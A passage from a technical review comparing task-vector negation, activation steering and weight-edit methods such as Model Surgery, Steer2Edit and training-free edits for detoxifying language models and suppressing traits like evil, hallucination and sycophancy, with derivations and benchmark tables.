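| Negation, λ = 1 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Steering, α = 1 | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
| Steering, α = 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Steering has to be twice as strong to match negation on the toxic input, and it then shifts the neutral input by the same amount. If only one text in twenty were toxic, ΔWμ would shrink to (0.05, 0) and α would have to be 20, but the shift on neutral text would be the same.

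Negation leaves the neutral input unchanged here only because that input has no component that ΔW acts on. A harmless input of (2, 3) would shift by (−1, 0), the same as under steering. A harmless input of (3, 1), perhaps a news report about abuse, would shift by (−1.5, 0), more than the toxic input does. Negation therefore has no advantage over steering when harmless text activates the weight change as strongly as toxic text does, and it is worse when harmless text activates it more.

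Real task vectors lie between these cases because they encode general English as well as abusive language. If the overlap is as large as in the earlier example of a single training step, negation is barely more selective than steering.

Some activation edits, such as conditional steering and projection, are selective too. Projecting out the direction (1, 0) turns the toxic input into (0, 1) and leaves the neutral input unchanged. Projection and the ΔW in the example are both rank-one edits, meaning that each can write only a single direction, by an amount that depends on the input. The effect on neutral text therefore depends more on whether the shift is constant or varies with the input than on whether the developer edits weights or activations. Methods such as *Steer2Edit* (2026) turn a steering vector into a weight edit.

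### From one layer to a whole network

The split is exact for one linear layer, but a task vector usually changes many matrices at once. If negation changes two linear layers in a row, the result is

(W₂ − λΔW₂)(W₁ − λΔW₁)h = W₂W₁h − λ(ΔW₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁)h + λ²ΔW₂ΔW₁h

The λ² term appears because the second layer's change acts on activations that the first layer's change has already altered. Its coefficient grows from 0.01 at λ = 0.1 to 1 at λ = 1. A calculation that treats each layer separately leaves this term out.

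Networks also contain nonlinear steps. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Subtracting 1 from inputs of 3, 0.5 and −2 lowers ReLU's outputs by 1, 0.5 and 0. A constant shift before a nonlinear step thus becomes an input-dependent shift after it. This makes the exact split impossible, but it also lets a fixed steering vector affect the output differently for different texts.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, extend the split to a whole network by approximation. Let h(x, s) be the activation at a chosen layer for text x after adding s times the task vector to the weights, so that negation corresponds to s = −λ. For small s,

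h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s, with the derivative taken at s = 0

The derivative still depends on the text, so they average it over many texts to get a steering vector. For one linear layer, the derivative is ΔWh and its average is ΔWμ, as before.

They prove an upper bound on each of the two errors this introduces. Ignoring curvature causes an error of at most a constant times s², so halving the strength s cuts the bound to a quarter. Averaging over texts causes a mean squared error of at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between any two inputs and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes with the input.

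Kunda and colleagues tested the conversion by adding behaviors rather than subtracting them. They trained LoRA modules that made three small models answer with overcomplicated analogies, in bullet points, or in archaic language. They then converted the modules into steering vectors and used a classifier to check how often the outputs showed the intended behaviors, separately and in combination.

| Method | Average share of outputs with the intended behavior |
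|---|---|
| Task vectors added to the weights, all layers | 78.2% |
| Steering vectors converted from them, one layer | 42.6% |
| Best existing steering method, one layer | 30.3% |
| Contrastive activation addition, one layer | 27.4% |

The converted vectors did better than vectors made from activations, but they lost nearly half of what the weight changes achieved. Some of that loss comes from using a constant shift and some from steering at only one layer, but these figures do not separate the two. Their advantage over the best existing method also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the converted vectors reached 55.4 percent and the best existing method reached 25.4 percent, while in Gemma-4-E2B the figures were 31.8 and 31.3 percent.

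Kunda and colleagues also developed a way to combine task vectors while penalizing curvature and input dependence. It raised the average for steering to 46.4 percent. The error limits predict such an improvement, but the method also trains additional matrices, which could explain part of the gain.

How closely a weight change resembles steering also depends on which weights change. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* examines a simplified linear form of attention, the part of a layer that draws information from other tokens. The value and output matrices determine what attention writes into the residual stream, and a rank-one change to either shifts every activation along the same direction, whatever the data. The query and key matrices determine which tokens attention draws on, and a rank-one change to either produces shifts whose direction depends on the context. A steering vector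 would approximate such a change poorly, even if a gate chose the perfect strength for each input. In experiments that trained all four matrices together, the query and key changes contributed meaningfully to the result.

### The first-order equivalence

A transformer layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. In March 2026, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how fine-tuning and steering affect the kind of MLP found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen:

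MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A small shift Δh in the input changes the output by approximately

W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ]

Small changes to the weights give almost the same expression, with ΔW_g h in place of W_g Δh and ΔW_u h in place of W_u Δh. They also add a term, (ΔW_d)m, from the change in the last matrix. Both formulas are first-order, so they ignore products of small changes.

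Adila and colleagues conclude that developers should steer after the MLP, where a shift can include the extra term. They recommend steering later still, at the end of the whole layer, where the residual stream also contains attention's contribution. In a Llama model they examined, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 percent as large as the layer's output.

The formulas are less similar than the word "equivalence" suggests. To match the first two terms exactly, a single shift Δh would have to satisfy both W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h. In Llama 2 7B, that is 22,016 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which generally have no solution. The required shift also depends on h, so the result does not show that one fixed vector can replace a weight change.

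Adila and colleagues trained both fixed and input-dependent shifts at every layer on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and list processing, and compared their accuracy with that of full fine-tuning. In the rank-one version of the input-dependent shift, each layer adds one learned direction, scaled by an amount that depends on the activation.

| Average accuracy relative to full fine-tuning, in points | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
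|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 | −1.7 |
| Rank-one shift | −2.8 | −1.5 | −2.4 | −0.9 |

Input dependence helped in three of the four models, although the rank-one version also trains almost twice as many parameters. A larger, rank-8 input-dependent version came within a point of full fine-tuning on average. The difference was greatest on ListOps, a test of nested list operations, where Qwen ended 11.8 points below full fine-tuning with constant vectors, 13.5 with rank-one shifts and 3.1 with rank 8. Some tasks apparently need shifts in several directions that vary with the input.

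Steering can also make some changes that fine-tuning an MLP cannot. A layer adds the MLP's output F(x) to its input x, so changing the MLP leaves x in the residual stream. For example, if F is ReLU and x is −1, F(x) is zero and rescaling it has no effect, so the layer still returns −1. An edit after the layer can change that value directly. Similarly, steering can subtract abusive content that earlier layers have already written into the residual stream, while a change to a later MLP can only counteract it by writing something that cancels it. Adila and colleagues found that training both kinds of edit together often worked better than training either alone, as long as they forced the two to write in different directions.

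They warn that the equivalence is local and may fail when edits are large. Because they steered at every layer, their results don't show how much of the benefit came from the location and how much from steering everywhere. They also did not study side effects in depth. These limits all matter for detoxification, which often needs edits strong enough to raise perplexity noticeably, and the first-order formulas are little help in predicting the effects of such strong edits.

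### How much a constant vector can reproduce

The best evidence that constant vectors can replace a large trained weight change comes from image generators. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, studied models that turn random noise into a picture step by step. Other developers had improved these models with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to raise a reward score. The rewards measured, for example, whether the picture contained the requested words or how much people would like it.

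Meral and colleagues froze the original models' weights and added constant vectors to the output of every block. The vectors could differ between blocks and between early and late steps, but were the same for every prompt. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they contained 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA module they were meant to replace. The researchers fitted the vectors so that the steered model's predictions matched those of the improved model.

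In six image models, the fitted vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3 percent of the gain in reward. This is surprising for a skill such as writing requested words, because the right change to the picture depends on the prompt.

The explanation is that the frozen layers turn the same vector into different changes. In these models, the parts of the picture draw information from the prompt through attention. If a part of the picture gives a share t of its attention to the text, adding one constant vector δ to all the text keys changes that share to t′, where

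t′/(1 − t′) = t/(1 − t) · exp(q · δ/√d)

Here q is that part's query vector, and d is its length. Suppose two parts of a picture each give 20 percent of their attention to the text. If the exponent is 1.39 for the first part and 0 for the second, the first now gives the text 50 percent and the second still gives it 20 percent. When Meral and colleagues replaced the text information used by the picture with that of the unsteered model, only 20.5 percent of the gain in writing words remained.

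The choice of constant vector made a large difference. Using the average change in activations between the two models, the counterpart of ΔWμ, recovered 61 to 79 percent of the gain for rewards based on human preference, but only 21.5 percent for writing words and 12.2 percent for composing several objects. For writing words, almost all of the benefit came from a direction perpendicular to the average. The average is the constant that best reproduces the change in one layer's activations, but another constant may better reproduce the network's final output.

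Xu and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. They trained a weight change, a LoRA module and a steering vector for the same layer, and compared them with a steering vector computed as a difference of averages. On a test of the model's answers to questions about psychopathic traits, unedited Gemma-2-9B scored 50 percent. The difference of averages raised the score to 53 percent, the trained vector to 97 percent, and LoRA with the same training objective to 100 percent. Some of the weakness of steering in earlier experiments may therefore come from averaging rather than from using a constant shift.

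Constant vectors also reproduced unwanted effects of the weight change. Training one model for human preference had reduced both the color intensity of its pictures and the variety among pictures for the same prompt by nearly half. Steering the original model caused almost exactly the same losses, so using activations instead of weights does not by itself avoid side effects.

The vectors worked less well when fine-tuning had taught a model something new. For models that had learned to draw particular fictional people from examples, they recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain in likeness, less than a LoRA module of the same size. Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model toward what it can already do. A toxic task vector comes from training on examples but mainly increases a behavior the model already has, so the results for either kind of training could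 be the better guide. The study covers only adding improvements to image and video models, so it does not show how well a constant vector would reproduce the effect of subtracting a toxic task vector from a language model.

### What happens as the edit gets stronger

The first-order results don't cover strong edits, so Xu and colleagues measured the models' response directly. They changed one layer in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using weight changes, LoRA and steering vectors, and varied the multiplier m in both directions. The behaviors they tested included psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering.

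They separated the intended effect from the damage by using pairs of answers to the same question. In each pair, one answer shows the concept and the other shows its opposite, such as a favorable and an unfavorable restaurant review. If the model gives them probabilities P₁ and P₂, then

preference log-odds = ln(P₁/P₂)

utility log-odds = ln( (P₁ + P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂) )

Preference measures which of two opposite answers the model favors. Utility is meant to measure whether the model can still produce a sensible answer either way. Suppose an edit lowers the first answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.002 and the second's from 0.01 to 0.008. Preference falls from 1.10 to −1.39, so the model now favors the second answer. Utility also falls, from −3.18 to −4.60, because the combined probability of the two answers has dropped from 0.04 to 0.01.

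Unlike λ and α, these scores put weight changes and steering on a common scale. But the utility score counts only two particular answers, so a model that switched to a different but equally good review would also lose utility.

All the methods produced similar curves. Preference changed in three stages:

- At small multipliers it changed roughly in a straight line. A slope of −0.69 per unit, for example, would halve the odds of the unwanted answer with each unit of strength.
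- In a transitional region, the slope changed noticeably.
- At large multipliers the curve flattened out, so more strength made little further difference.

Utility was highest near m = 0 and declined in both directions before it also leveled off. Stronger subtraction from either weights or activations therefore damaged the model, and past a certain point it kept doing so while preference barely changed.

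Xu and colleagues explain these curves with the idea of an activation manifold, a small region of activation space where a model's activations normally lie. They make two assumptions:

- For texts that the model handles well, activations lie on or near this region with high probability.
- The rest of the network handles an activation less reliably the further it is from the region. Stronger edits move activations further away on average, and this causes most of the loss of ability.

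They describe the loss with a validity factor D between 0 and 1:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

In this formula, m₀ is the multiplier at which the edited activation meets the normal region, L sets how far an edit can go before validity falls, and p sets how steep the fall is. Adding and subtracting have separate values of all three, so the damage need not be symmetric. The two scores are then

preference log-odds = (a·m + c)·D(m) + constant

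utility log-odds = k·D(m) + constant

where a measures how well the edit lines up with the target concept, and c and k depend on the unedited model. The edit changes preference both by moving the activation toward or away from the concept and by lowering validity. It changes utility only through validity.

A simple case reproduces the stages. Let a = 1, c = 0, m₀ = 0, L = 100 and p = ½, and set the constants to zero. For subtraction, the formulas give

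| Multiplier m | Preference log-odds | Validity D |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| −5 | −4.5 | 0.89 |
| −10 | −7.1 | 0.71 |
| −30 | −9.5 | 0.32 |
| −100 | −10.0 | 0.10 |

The first five units lower preference by 4.5 and reduce validity by about 10%. The last 70 units lower preference by only another 0.5 and reduce validity from 0.32 to 0.10.

The formulas fitted the measured curves closely, explaining more than 95 percent of the variation in most settings. This supports the formulas as a description of the curves, but it is weaker evidence for the manifold. The curves are smooth and the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, so a good fit is not very surprising. The fits also don't measure how far any activation is from the normal region.

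If the explanation is right, it adds to what the two-input example shows about collateral damage. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, so a shift large enough to suppress toxicity could push the activations for neutral text out of the normal region. Negation could leave them inside it, but only if the task vector changes them only slightly. Xu and colleagues did not test this on toxic and neutral inputs separately.

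They acknowledge that very large or diverse models may not have such a well-structured region, and that their experiments explore little safety-critical content. They also changed the weights in only one layer. An ordinary task vector changes many layers, and the effects can compound as λ grows, so its curve could have a different shape.

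## Experiments that compare the two on the same model

In two experiments, researchers subtracted a task vector and, separately, a steering vector from the same language model, then measured what each edit removed and what it damaged. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B less toxic. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (September 2026), Perin, Boscaini and colleagues tried to stop Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B from acting out three unwanted character traits. Task vectors did better in most of these tests. However, both papers used a fairly weak form of steering, and both were written to promote another method, which turns a direction in activation space into a change of weights.

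### Detoxifying Llama 2 7B

Wang and colleagues derived the task vector from a copy of the model that they fine-tuned on toxic comments. Their steering baseline subtracts a toxicity probe from the activations after the last layer. A probe is the weight vector of a linear classifier that uses the model's activations to distinguish toxic text from harmless text. The probe they trained for their own method classified 90 percent of unseen comments correctly. They also trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

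| Llama 2 7B | Unedited | Negated task vector | Subtracted probe | DPO | Model Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 79.1 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 68.7 | 39.9 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 51.4 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K | 14.6 | 14.7 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 14.4 |
| BBH | 39.0 | 30.1 | 15.7 | 39.1 | 37.7 |
| MMLU | 41.7 | 37.8 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 41.7 |
| TyDiQA | 48.1 | 43.4 | 21.3 | 47.9 | 45.6 |
| Average ability | 35.9 | 31.5 | 21.6 | 35.6 | 34.9 |
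| Perplexity | 6.10 | 7.69 | 7.76 | 6.67 | 6.53 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, the two subtractions reduced toxicity by nearly the same amount and raised perplexity to nearly the same value, so their other side effects are easy to compare. Negating the task vector lowered average ability by 4.4 points, while subtracting the probe lowered it by 14.3. On MMLU, negation removed about a quarter of the model's margin over guessing, and subtracting the probe removed about half.

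The probe cut BBH and TyDiQA scores by more than half but slightly raised the GSM8K score. Measuring only perplexity and math would have shown no difference between the two edits.

The probe reduced toxicity on ToxiGen by 25.6 points, compared with 6.0 for the task vector. Some of that difference may be a side effect of the damage to the model. The ToxiGen prompts are lists of hateful statements for the model to continue, and a model that has lost half of its reading-comprehension score may also be worse at continuing a list.

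DPO did better than the task vector on every measure except GSM8K, where the difference was negligible, and it took the same 6.9 hours of training. A developer who has time to fine-tune a toxic copy of this model could instead train the model directly with DPO. Fine-tuning on comments labeled non-toxic did much worse, raising the ToxiGen score to 86.7. Wang and colleagues attribute this to abusive comments that were mislabeled as non-toxic. Negating the task vector avoids this problem because the fine-tuning uses only the toxic comments.

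### Why subtracting the probe is a weak form of steering

A good detector is not necessarily a good direction to subtract. Suppose toxic and harmless activations differ on average by 2 in one component and by 1 in another, and the second component varies much less from text to text, with a tenth of the variance. If the variation in the two components is independent and follows a bell curve, the best linear classifier gives them weights in the ratio

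2/1 : 1/0.1 = 2 : 10

It relies mostly on the second component because that one is less noisy. Subtracting these weights would therefore mainly change the second component, although the texts differ more in the first. The difference between the texts' averages would be (2, 1).

The location matters too. After the last layer, the model only rescales each activation and multiplies it by an output matrix U, which gives a score for every possible next token. Leaving out the rescaling, the edit does this:

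U(h − αp) = Uh − αUp

where p is the probe. The second term is the same in every context, so the edit works like a fixed list of encouraged and discouraged words. An edit in the middle of the network can have different effects on different texts, because later layers still process it.

Tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that detoxification happens in the middle layers. Their method normally edits all the layers, which gives a ToxiGen score of 39.9. When they left the second quarter of the layers unedited, the score rose to 76.4, close to that of the unedited model. Leaving the first quarter unedited raised it only to 41.5.

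### Model Surgery

Model Surgery uses a probe as well, but adds it to some of the weights instead of subtracting it from the activations. In each layer's MLP, a "gate" matrix has one row per neuron. The product of that row with the incoming activation determines how active the neuron is, and a negative product largely switches it off. Wang and colleagues pick the rows that point most nearly opposite to the toxicity probe, which belong to neurons that tend to be off during toxic text. They then add the probe to each of those rows:

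w_new = w + αp, with α = 1.08

Suppose a toxic activation's dot product is −2 with a row and 3 with the probe. After the edit, the row's dot product with that activation is −2 + 1.08 · 3 = 1.24, so the neuron switches on and pushes the output away from toxicity. For a math problem, the probe's dot product is close to zero, so the neuron behaves almost as before. The edit changes 16,384 of 352,256 rows and takes half an hour.

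As an alternative, Wang and colleagues subtracted the probe from the rows most closely aligned with it. The ToxiGen score stayed at 79.9, and the RealToxicityPrompts score fell only to 34.8. Adding the probe to randomly chosen rows gave scores of 74.5 and 15.0, respectively. Choosing the right rows therefore mattered a great deal for ToxiGen and less for RealToxicityPrompts.

The same direction also worked less well when used to train the whole model. Adjusting all the weights to push activations away from the toxic side of the fixed classifier lowered the scores to 74.8 and 19.3, close to those of the negated task vector. Model Surgery's advantage thus comes from both the direction and how the method applies it.

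All these figures come from one paper, including the ones that Damirchi and colleagues reused.

### Suppressing traits that a prompt asks for

Perin and colleagues used a test that Chen and colleagues designed for persona vectors. It covers three traits: evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (flattering the user). Each prompt combines one of 20 questions with one of five system prompts (instructions given before the conversation) that tell the model to show the trait. The researchers sampled ten replies to each of the 100 combinations, and GPT-4.1-mini scored every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

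Without these instructions, the unedited models scored zero for evil. The test therefore measures whether an edit can override a request for bad behavior, rather than whether it can reduce a tendency the model shows on its own.

Perin and colleagues built the steering vector from the model's answers to questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. They discarded answers that were incoherent or did not follow the instruction, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. They subtracted this vector at layer 16 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen. They built the task vector by training a LoRA module on the trait-showing answers for five epochs. The module covered all linear layers, and they also trained the model's input and output token embeddings.

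| | Trait, unedited | Trait, steering | Trait, task vector | MMLU, steering | MMLU, task vector | GSM8K, steering | GSM8K, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.42 | 58.67 | 8.59 | 68.70 | 67.64 | 74.91 | 75.89 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.53 | 79.13 | 26.02 | 67.21 | 67.36 | 77.26 | 75.59 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.06 | 53.65 | 32.29 | 68.06 | 66.96 | 76.27 | 76.72 |
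| Qwen, evil | 69.85 | 12.77 | 24.46 | 71.59 | 71.68 | 78.32 | 79.68 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.94 | 38.61 | 33.66 | 71.02 | 71.88 | 74.30 | 76.72 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.72 | 10.88 | 10.48 | 71.48 | 71.73 | 75.59 | 79.76 |

Unedited Llama scores 68.26 on MMLU and 77.10 on GSM8K, and unedited Qwen scores 71.83 and 78.54.

In Llama, the task vectors suppressed every trait much more than steering did. Neither method did much damage. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the standard error of a difference between two models is about 1.6 points, and none of the GSM8K changes is clearly larger than chance would produce. Since the task vectors removed far more of each trait while doing similar damage, their lead in Llama is unlikely to come only from a stronger setting.

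Results on Qwen are more mixed. Steering was better at suppressing evil. The task vector led by 5 points on hallucination, but that is only about 1.2 standard errors, even if the 100 prompts are treated as independent. The two methods tied on sycophancy. For hallucination and sycophancy, steering hurt math more, lowering GSM8K accuracy by 4.2 and 3.0 points respectively. The task vector lowered it by 1.8 points for hallucination and raised it by 1.2 for sycophancy.

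How well a vector induced a trait did not predict how well it suppressed that trait. When Perin and colleagues added the vectors to Qwen without instructing it to be evil, the task vector raised the evil score from 0 to 74, while the steering vector raised it only to 9. Subtracting the steering vector still suppressed the trait better than subtracting the task vector.

### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

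Perin and colleagues' own method starts from a steering vector but stores the edit in the weights. They call the result a "training-free task vector", but "training-free edit" is a clearer name because the result is not the difference between two models.

The method applies to any weight matrix W that writes into the residual stream. Let r be the steering vector for that matrix, scaled to length 1, and let μ be the average input to W on the texts used to make r. A singular value decomposition splits W into input directions vᵢ, all at right angles to one another, each with a strength σᵢ. The edit is

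ΔW = r qᵀ, where q = Σ sign(μ · vᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ

To suppress the trait, they replace W with W − αΔW. For an input x, this changes the output by −α(q · x)r, so the edit is rank-one.

Here is a small example. Let W have the input directions (1, 0) with strength 3 and (0, 1) with strength 1, and let μ = (1, −2). The signs are + and −, so q = (3, −1). With α = 0.04, three inputs give these shifts:

| Input x | q · x | Shift along r |
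|---|---|---|
| (1, −2), the average input | 5 | −0.20 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | −0.04 |
| (−1, 0) | −3 | +0.12 |

The signs in q ensure only that the average input moves away from the trait, so individual inputs can still move toward it, as the last one does.

Perin and colleagues prove three properties of the edit:

- **Equal size.** ΔW has the same overall magnitude as W, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This follows because the vᵢ are at right angles, so the length of q is √(Σσᵢ²) whatever the signs are.
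- **Correct direction on average.** For the average input, q · μ = Σσᵢ|μ · vᵢ|, which cannot be negative. Adding the edit therefore never pushes the average output away from the trait.
- **Linearity.** Adding the edits for two traits gives the same result as making one edit from the sum of their steering vectors. This is exact only if both traits use the same μ. In practice each trait has its own, so it holds approximately.

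Because of the equal-size property, α = 0.04 means that the edit is 4 percent as large as the matrix. The whole edit is in one output direction, r, while W writes in thousands. If a matrix in Llama wrote equally strongly in all 4,096 directions, its component along each would be 1/√4096, or about 1.6 percent, as large as the whole matrix. The edit would then be about two and a half times as large as W's original component along r.

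Only an experiment can show whether subtraction suppresses a behavior. Perin and colleagues edited the attention output matrix in a range of layers, six for the evil trait in Llama and 17 for hallucination. They compared this method with *Steer2Edit*, which also converts steering vectors into weight edits, and with contrastive weight steering, which builds a weight change from two fine-tuning runs, one on answers that show the trait and one on answers that avoid it.

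| Trait / MMLU / GSM8K | Training-free edit | *Steer2Edit* | Contrastive weight steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.49 / 68.34 / 76.72 | 0.13 / 63.63 / 77.10 | 1.64 / 68.39 / 77.18 |
| Llama, hallucination | 1.85 / 68.47 / 78.54 | 5.31 / 64.35 / 75.36 | 3.26 / 64.21 / 0.30 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 14.62 / 68.42 / 77.03 | 5.31 / 62.18 / 72.78 | 24.91 / 68.01 / 77.63 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.17 / 71.54 / 77.56 | 0.00 / 69.93 / 75.66 | 0.00 / 70.94 / 15.69 |
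| Qwen, hallucination | 0.14 / 69.73 / 72.63 | 34.31 / 24.11 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 71.44 / 74.60 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 3.14 / 71.68 / 78.70 | 3.69 / 69.41 / 72.71 | 5.79 / 71.41 / 80.43 |

The training-free edit suppressed all six traits more than steering or ordinary task vectors did. It caused noticeable damage only when suppressing hallucination in Qwen, which lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.9 points. Contrastive weight steering suppressed the traits about as well, but in two cases it destroyed most of the model's ability to solve math problems, while MMLU fell by at most 4 points. MMLU can fail to detect such damage because, unlike GSM8K, it doesn't require the model to write out a solution.

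The effects were much smaller when no prompt asked for the trait. The sycophancy edit cut Llama's score on the main test from 92 to 15, but on three sets of questions about users' opinions, sycophancy fell only from 95 to 92, from 91 to 88 and from 83 to 75. The hallucination edit raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 37.6 to 39.2 percent. Perin and colleagues did not run these tests on the task vectors or on steering, so we can't tell from them which would carry over better.

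### Does storing the edit in the weights help?

The training-free edit had a large lead over steering in the main test, even though it gets its direction from a steering vector. The edit covered many layers in that test and steering covered only one, so Perin and colleagues also compared them at a single layer, layer 16 of Llama, over a range of coefficients. They tried steering at the output of the whole layer and at the output of the attention part, where their edit acts. The training-free edit still gave a better trade-off between trait strength and MMLU accuracy, and they suggest that the advantage comes from encoding the edit in the weights.

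That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same edit can run on activations:

(W − αr qᵀ)x = Wx − α(q · x)r

Code that computed q · x at runtime and subtracted α(q · x)r from the attention output would produce exactly the same text as the training-free edit. Once the layer and site are matched, the remaining difference is that steering shifts every input equally, while the training-free edit shifts each input by an amount that depends on the input. The test is therefore better evidence for input-dependent edits than for weight edits. It also measured how well the methods induced a trait, so the trade-off could be different for suppression.

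### How *Steer2Edit* differs

*Steer2Edit* also makes rank-one edits, but it treats each attention head and each MLP neuron separately and leaves most of them alone. For a component with weights W, the edit is

ΔW = c · r kᵀ, where k = Wᵀr / |Wᵀr|

The vector k is the input direction to which the component already responds by writing along r. After the edit, the amount it writes along r is

r · (W + ΔW)x = (|Wᵀr| + c)(k · x)

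so the edit strengthens or weakens something that the component was already doing. The training-free edit, by contrast, makes every edited matrix write along r, whether or not it did so before.

The strength c depends on g, the cosine between r and the component's average output:

c = sign(g) · max(|g| − t, 0) / b

where t is a threshold and b limits the size of the edits. With t = 0.03 and b = 0.07, which are the values for attention heads in Perin and colleagues' test of evil in Llama, a component with g = 0.10 gets c = 1 and a component with g = 0.02 gets no edit.

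In its own experiments, *Steer2Edit* beat the best steering baseline by 9.8 percent on truthfulness and 12.2 percent on shortening the model's reasoning, at matched performance on unrelated tasks. It selected different components for the two goals. Truthfulness depended mostly on a few attention heads, while reasoning length depended on MLP neurons spread over many layers. Steering at a single layer barely shortened the reasoning.

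The method looks much worse in Perin and colleagues' tables. It lowered Llama's MMLU score by 4 to 6 points. For hallucination, it left Qwen with an MMLU score at chance level and an average coherence of 0.09 out of 100. The trait score of 34 in that case is not very informative because the replies were gibberish.

### Suppressing several traits at once

Developers usually want to remove more than one behavior. Perin and colleagues summed the three edits of each type, keeping the coefficients from the single-trait tests, and subtracted each sum.

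| All three traits suppressed | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama**, unedited | 95.42 | 97.53 | 92.06 | 68.26 | 77.10 |
| Steering | 17.05 | 56.22 | 28.34 | 67.04 | 55.04 |
| Task vectors | 0.25 | 44.71 | 6.16 | 59.62 | 32.90 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 0.00 | 5.55 | 5.50 | 61.39 | 1.52 |
| *Steer2Edit* | 0.51 | 12.46 | 2.11 | 39.32 | 32.30 |
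| Training-free edit | 0.03 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 68.36 | 79.15 |
| **Qwen**, unedited | 69.85 | 79.94 | 64.72 | 71.83 | 78.54 |
| Steering | 1.17 | 29.16 | 3.30 | 70.60 | 6.22 |
| Task vectors | 3.19 | 31.83 | 6.52 | 71.81 | 74.00 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 0.00 | 0.05 | 6.83 | 70.37 | 60.50 |
| *Steer2Edit* | 2.10 | 36.46 | 10.69 | 48.99 | 3.71 |
| Training-free edit | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 69.73 | 69.60 |

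Applying the edits together did much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In Llama, the three steering vectors lowered GSM8K accuracy by a total of 2.9 points when applied one at a time and by 22.1 points when applied together. For the task vectors, the figures were 3.1 and 44.2. This fits the curves that Xu and colleagues measured, in which ability stays nearly constant for weak edits and falls for stronger ones. Three edits that are harmless separately can combine into one well past the strength at which ability starts to fall.

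Which method did more damage depended on the model. In Llama, the task vectors lowered math accuracy twice as much as steering did, though they also suppressed the traits more. In Qwen, steering nearly eliminated the ability to solve math problems, while the task vectors lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points and left about as much of each trait as steering did. But the task vectors also damaged Qwen in a way that did not show up on either benchmark. When a prompt asked for evil behavior, the average coherence of its replies fell from 89 to 43 out of 100 after the edit.

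Subtracting more task vectors did not always reduce a given trait further. In Llama, subtracting the hallucination vector alone brought the hallucination score down to 26, but subtracting all three left it at 45. With steering, the score was 79 using the hallucination vector alone and 56 using all three.

The traits also overlap. In Qwen, the training-free edit against hallucination lowered the evil score to 0.02, slightly further than the edit against evil did, and lowered sycophancy from 65 to 7. All the vectors come from comparing replies under opposite system prompts, and the test uses prompts of the same kind, so the vectors may partly represent obeying an instruction to play a role. Subtracting one would then make the model ignore whatever role it was given. This would also help explain why the sycophancy edits had such small effects when no system prompt asked for sycophancy.

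Overlap also makes a combined edit stronger. The sum of three vectors of equal length is √3, or about 1.7, times as long as each one if they are at right angles, and three times as long if they point the same way. A natural correction would be to lower the coefficients before adding the vectors, but Perin and colleagues did not try this. Their table covers only simple addition, which may be far from the best combination that either method can reach.

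Wang and colleagues detoxified Llama 2 7B, then trained a new probe on the edited model and used it to make the model's tone more negative. Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts stayed at about 5 percent, and average ability fell from 34.9 to 33.2. The second probe could account for the first edit because it was trained on the edited model, but the test covered only two edits, and only one of them suppressed a behavior.

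### How fair the comparisons are

Perin and colleagues did not tune any method for suppression. For the methods with an adjustable strength, they chose the setting that induced a trait most strongly while average coherence stayed at 70 or above, then reversed its sign. But inducing and suppressing can do very different damage at the same strength. In their results, the *Steer2Edit* setting for hallucination in Qwen gave a GSM8K accuracy of 76.6 percent when they added the edit and 0.8 percent when they subtracted it. The *Steer2Edit* formula may explain this difference. If a component's original strength along r is 0.5 and c is 1, adding the edit triples the component's contribution, while subtracting it changes 0.5 to −0.5, so the component works against its original function.

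Steering may have been too weak in the reversed settings. For hallucination, the steered replies had an average coherence of 80 in Llama and 87 in Qwen, well above the minimum of 70. For sycophancy in Llama, the chosen coefficient of 1.2 was the highest one tried, so the search may have stopped too early. The paper describes no search over λ for the task vectors, and a different λ might have improved their results as well.

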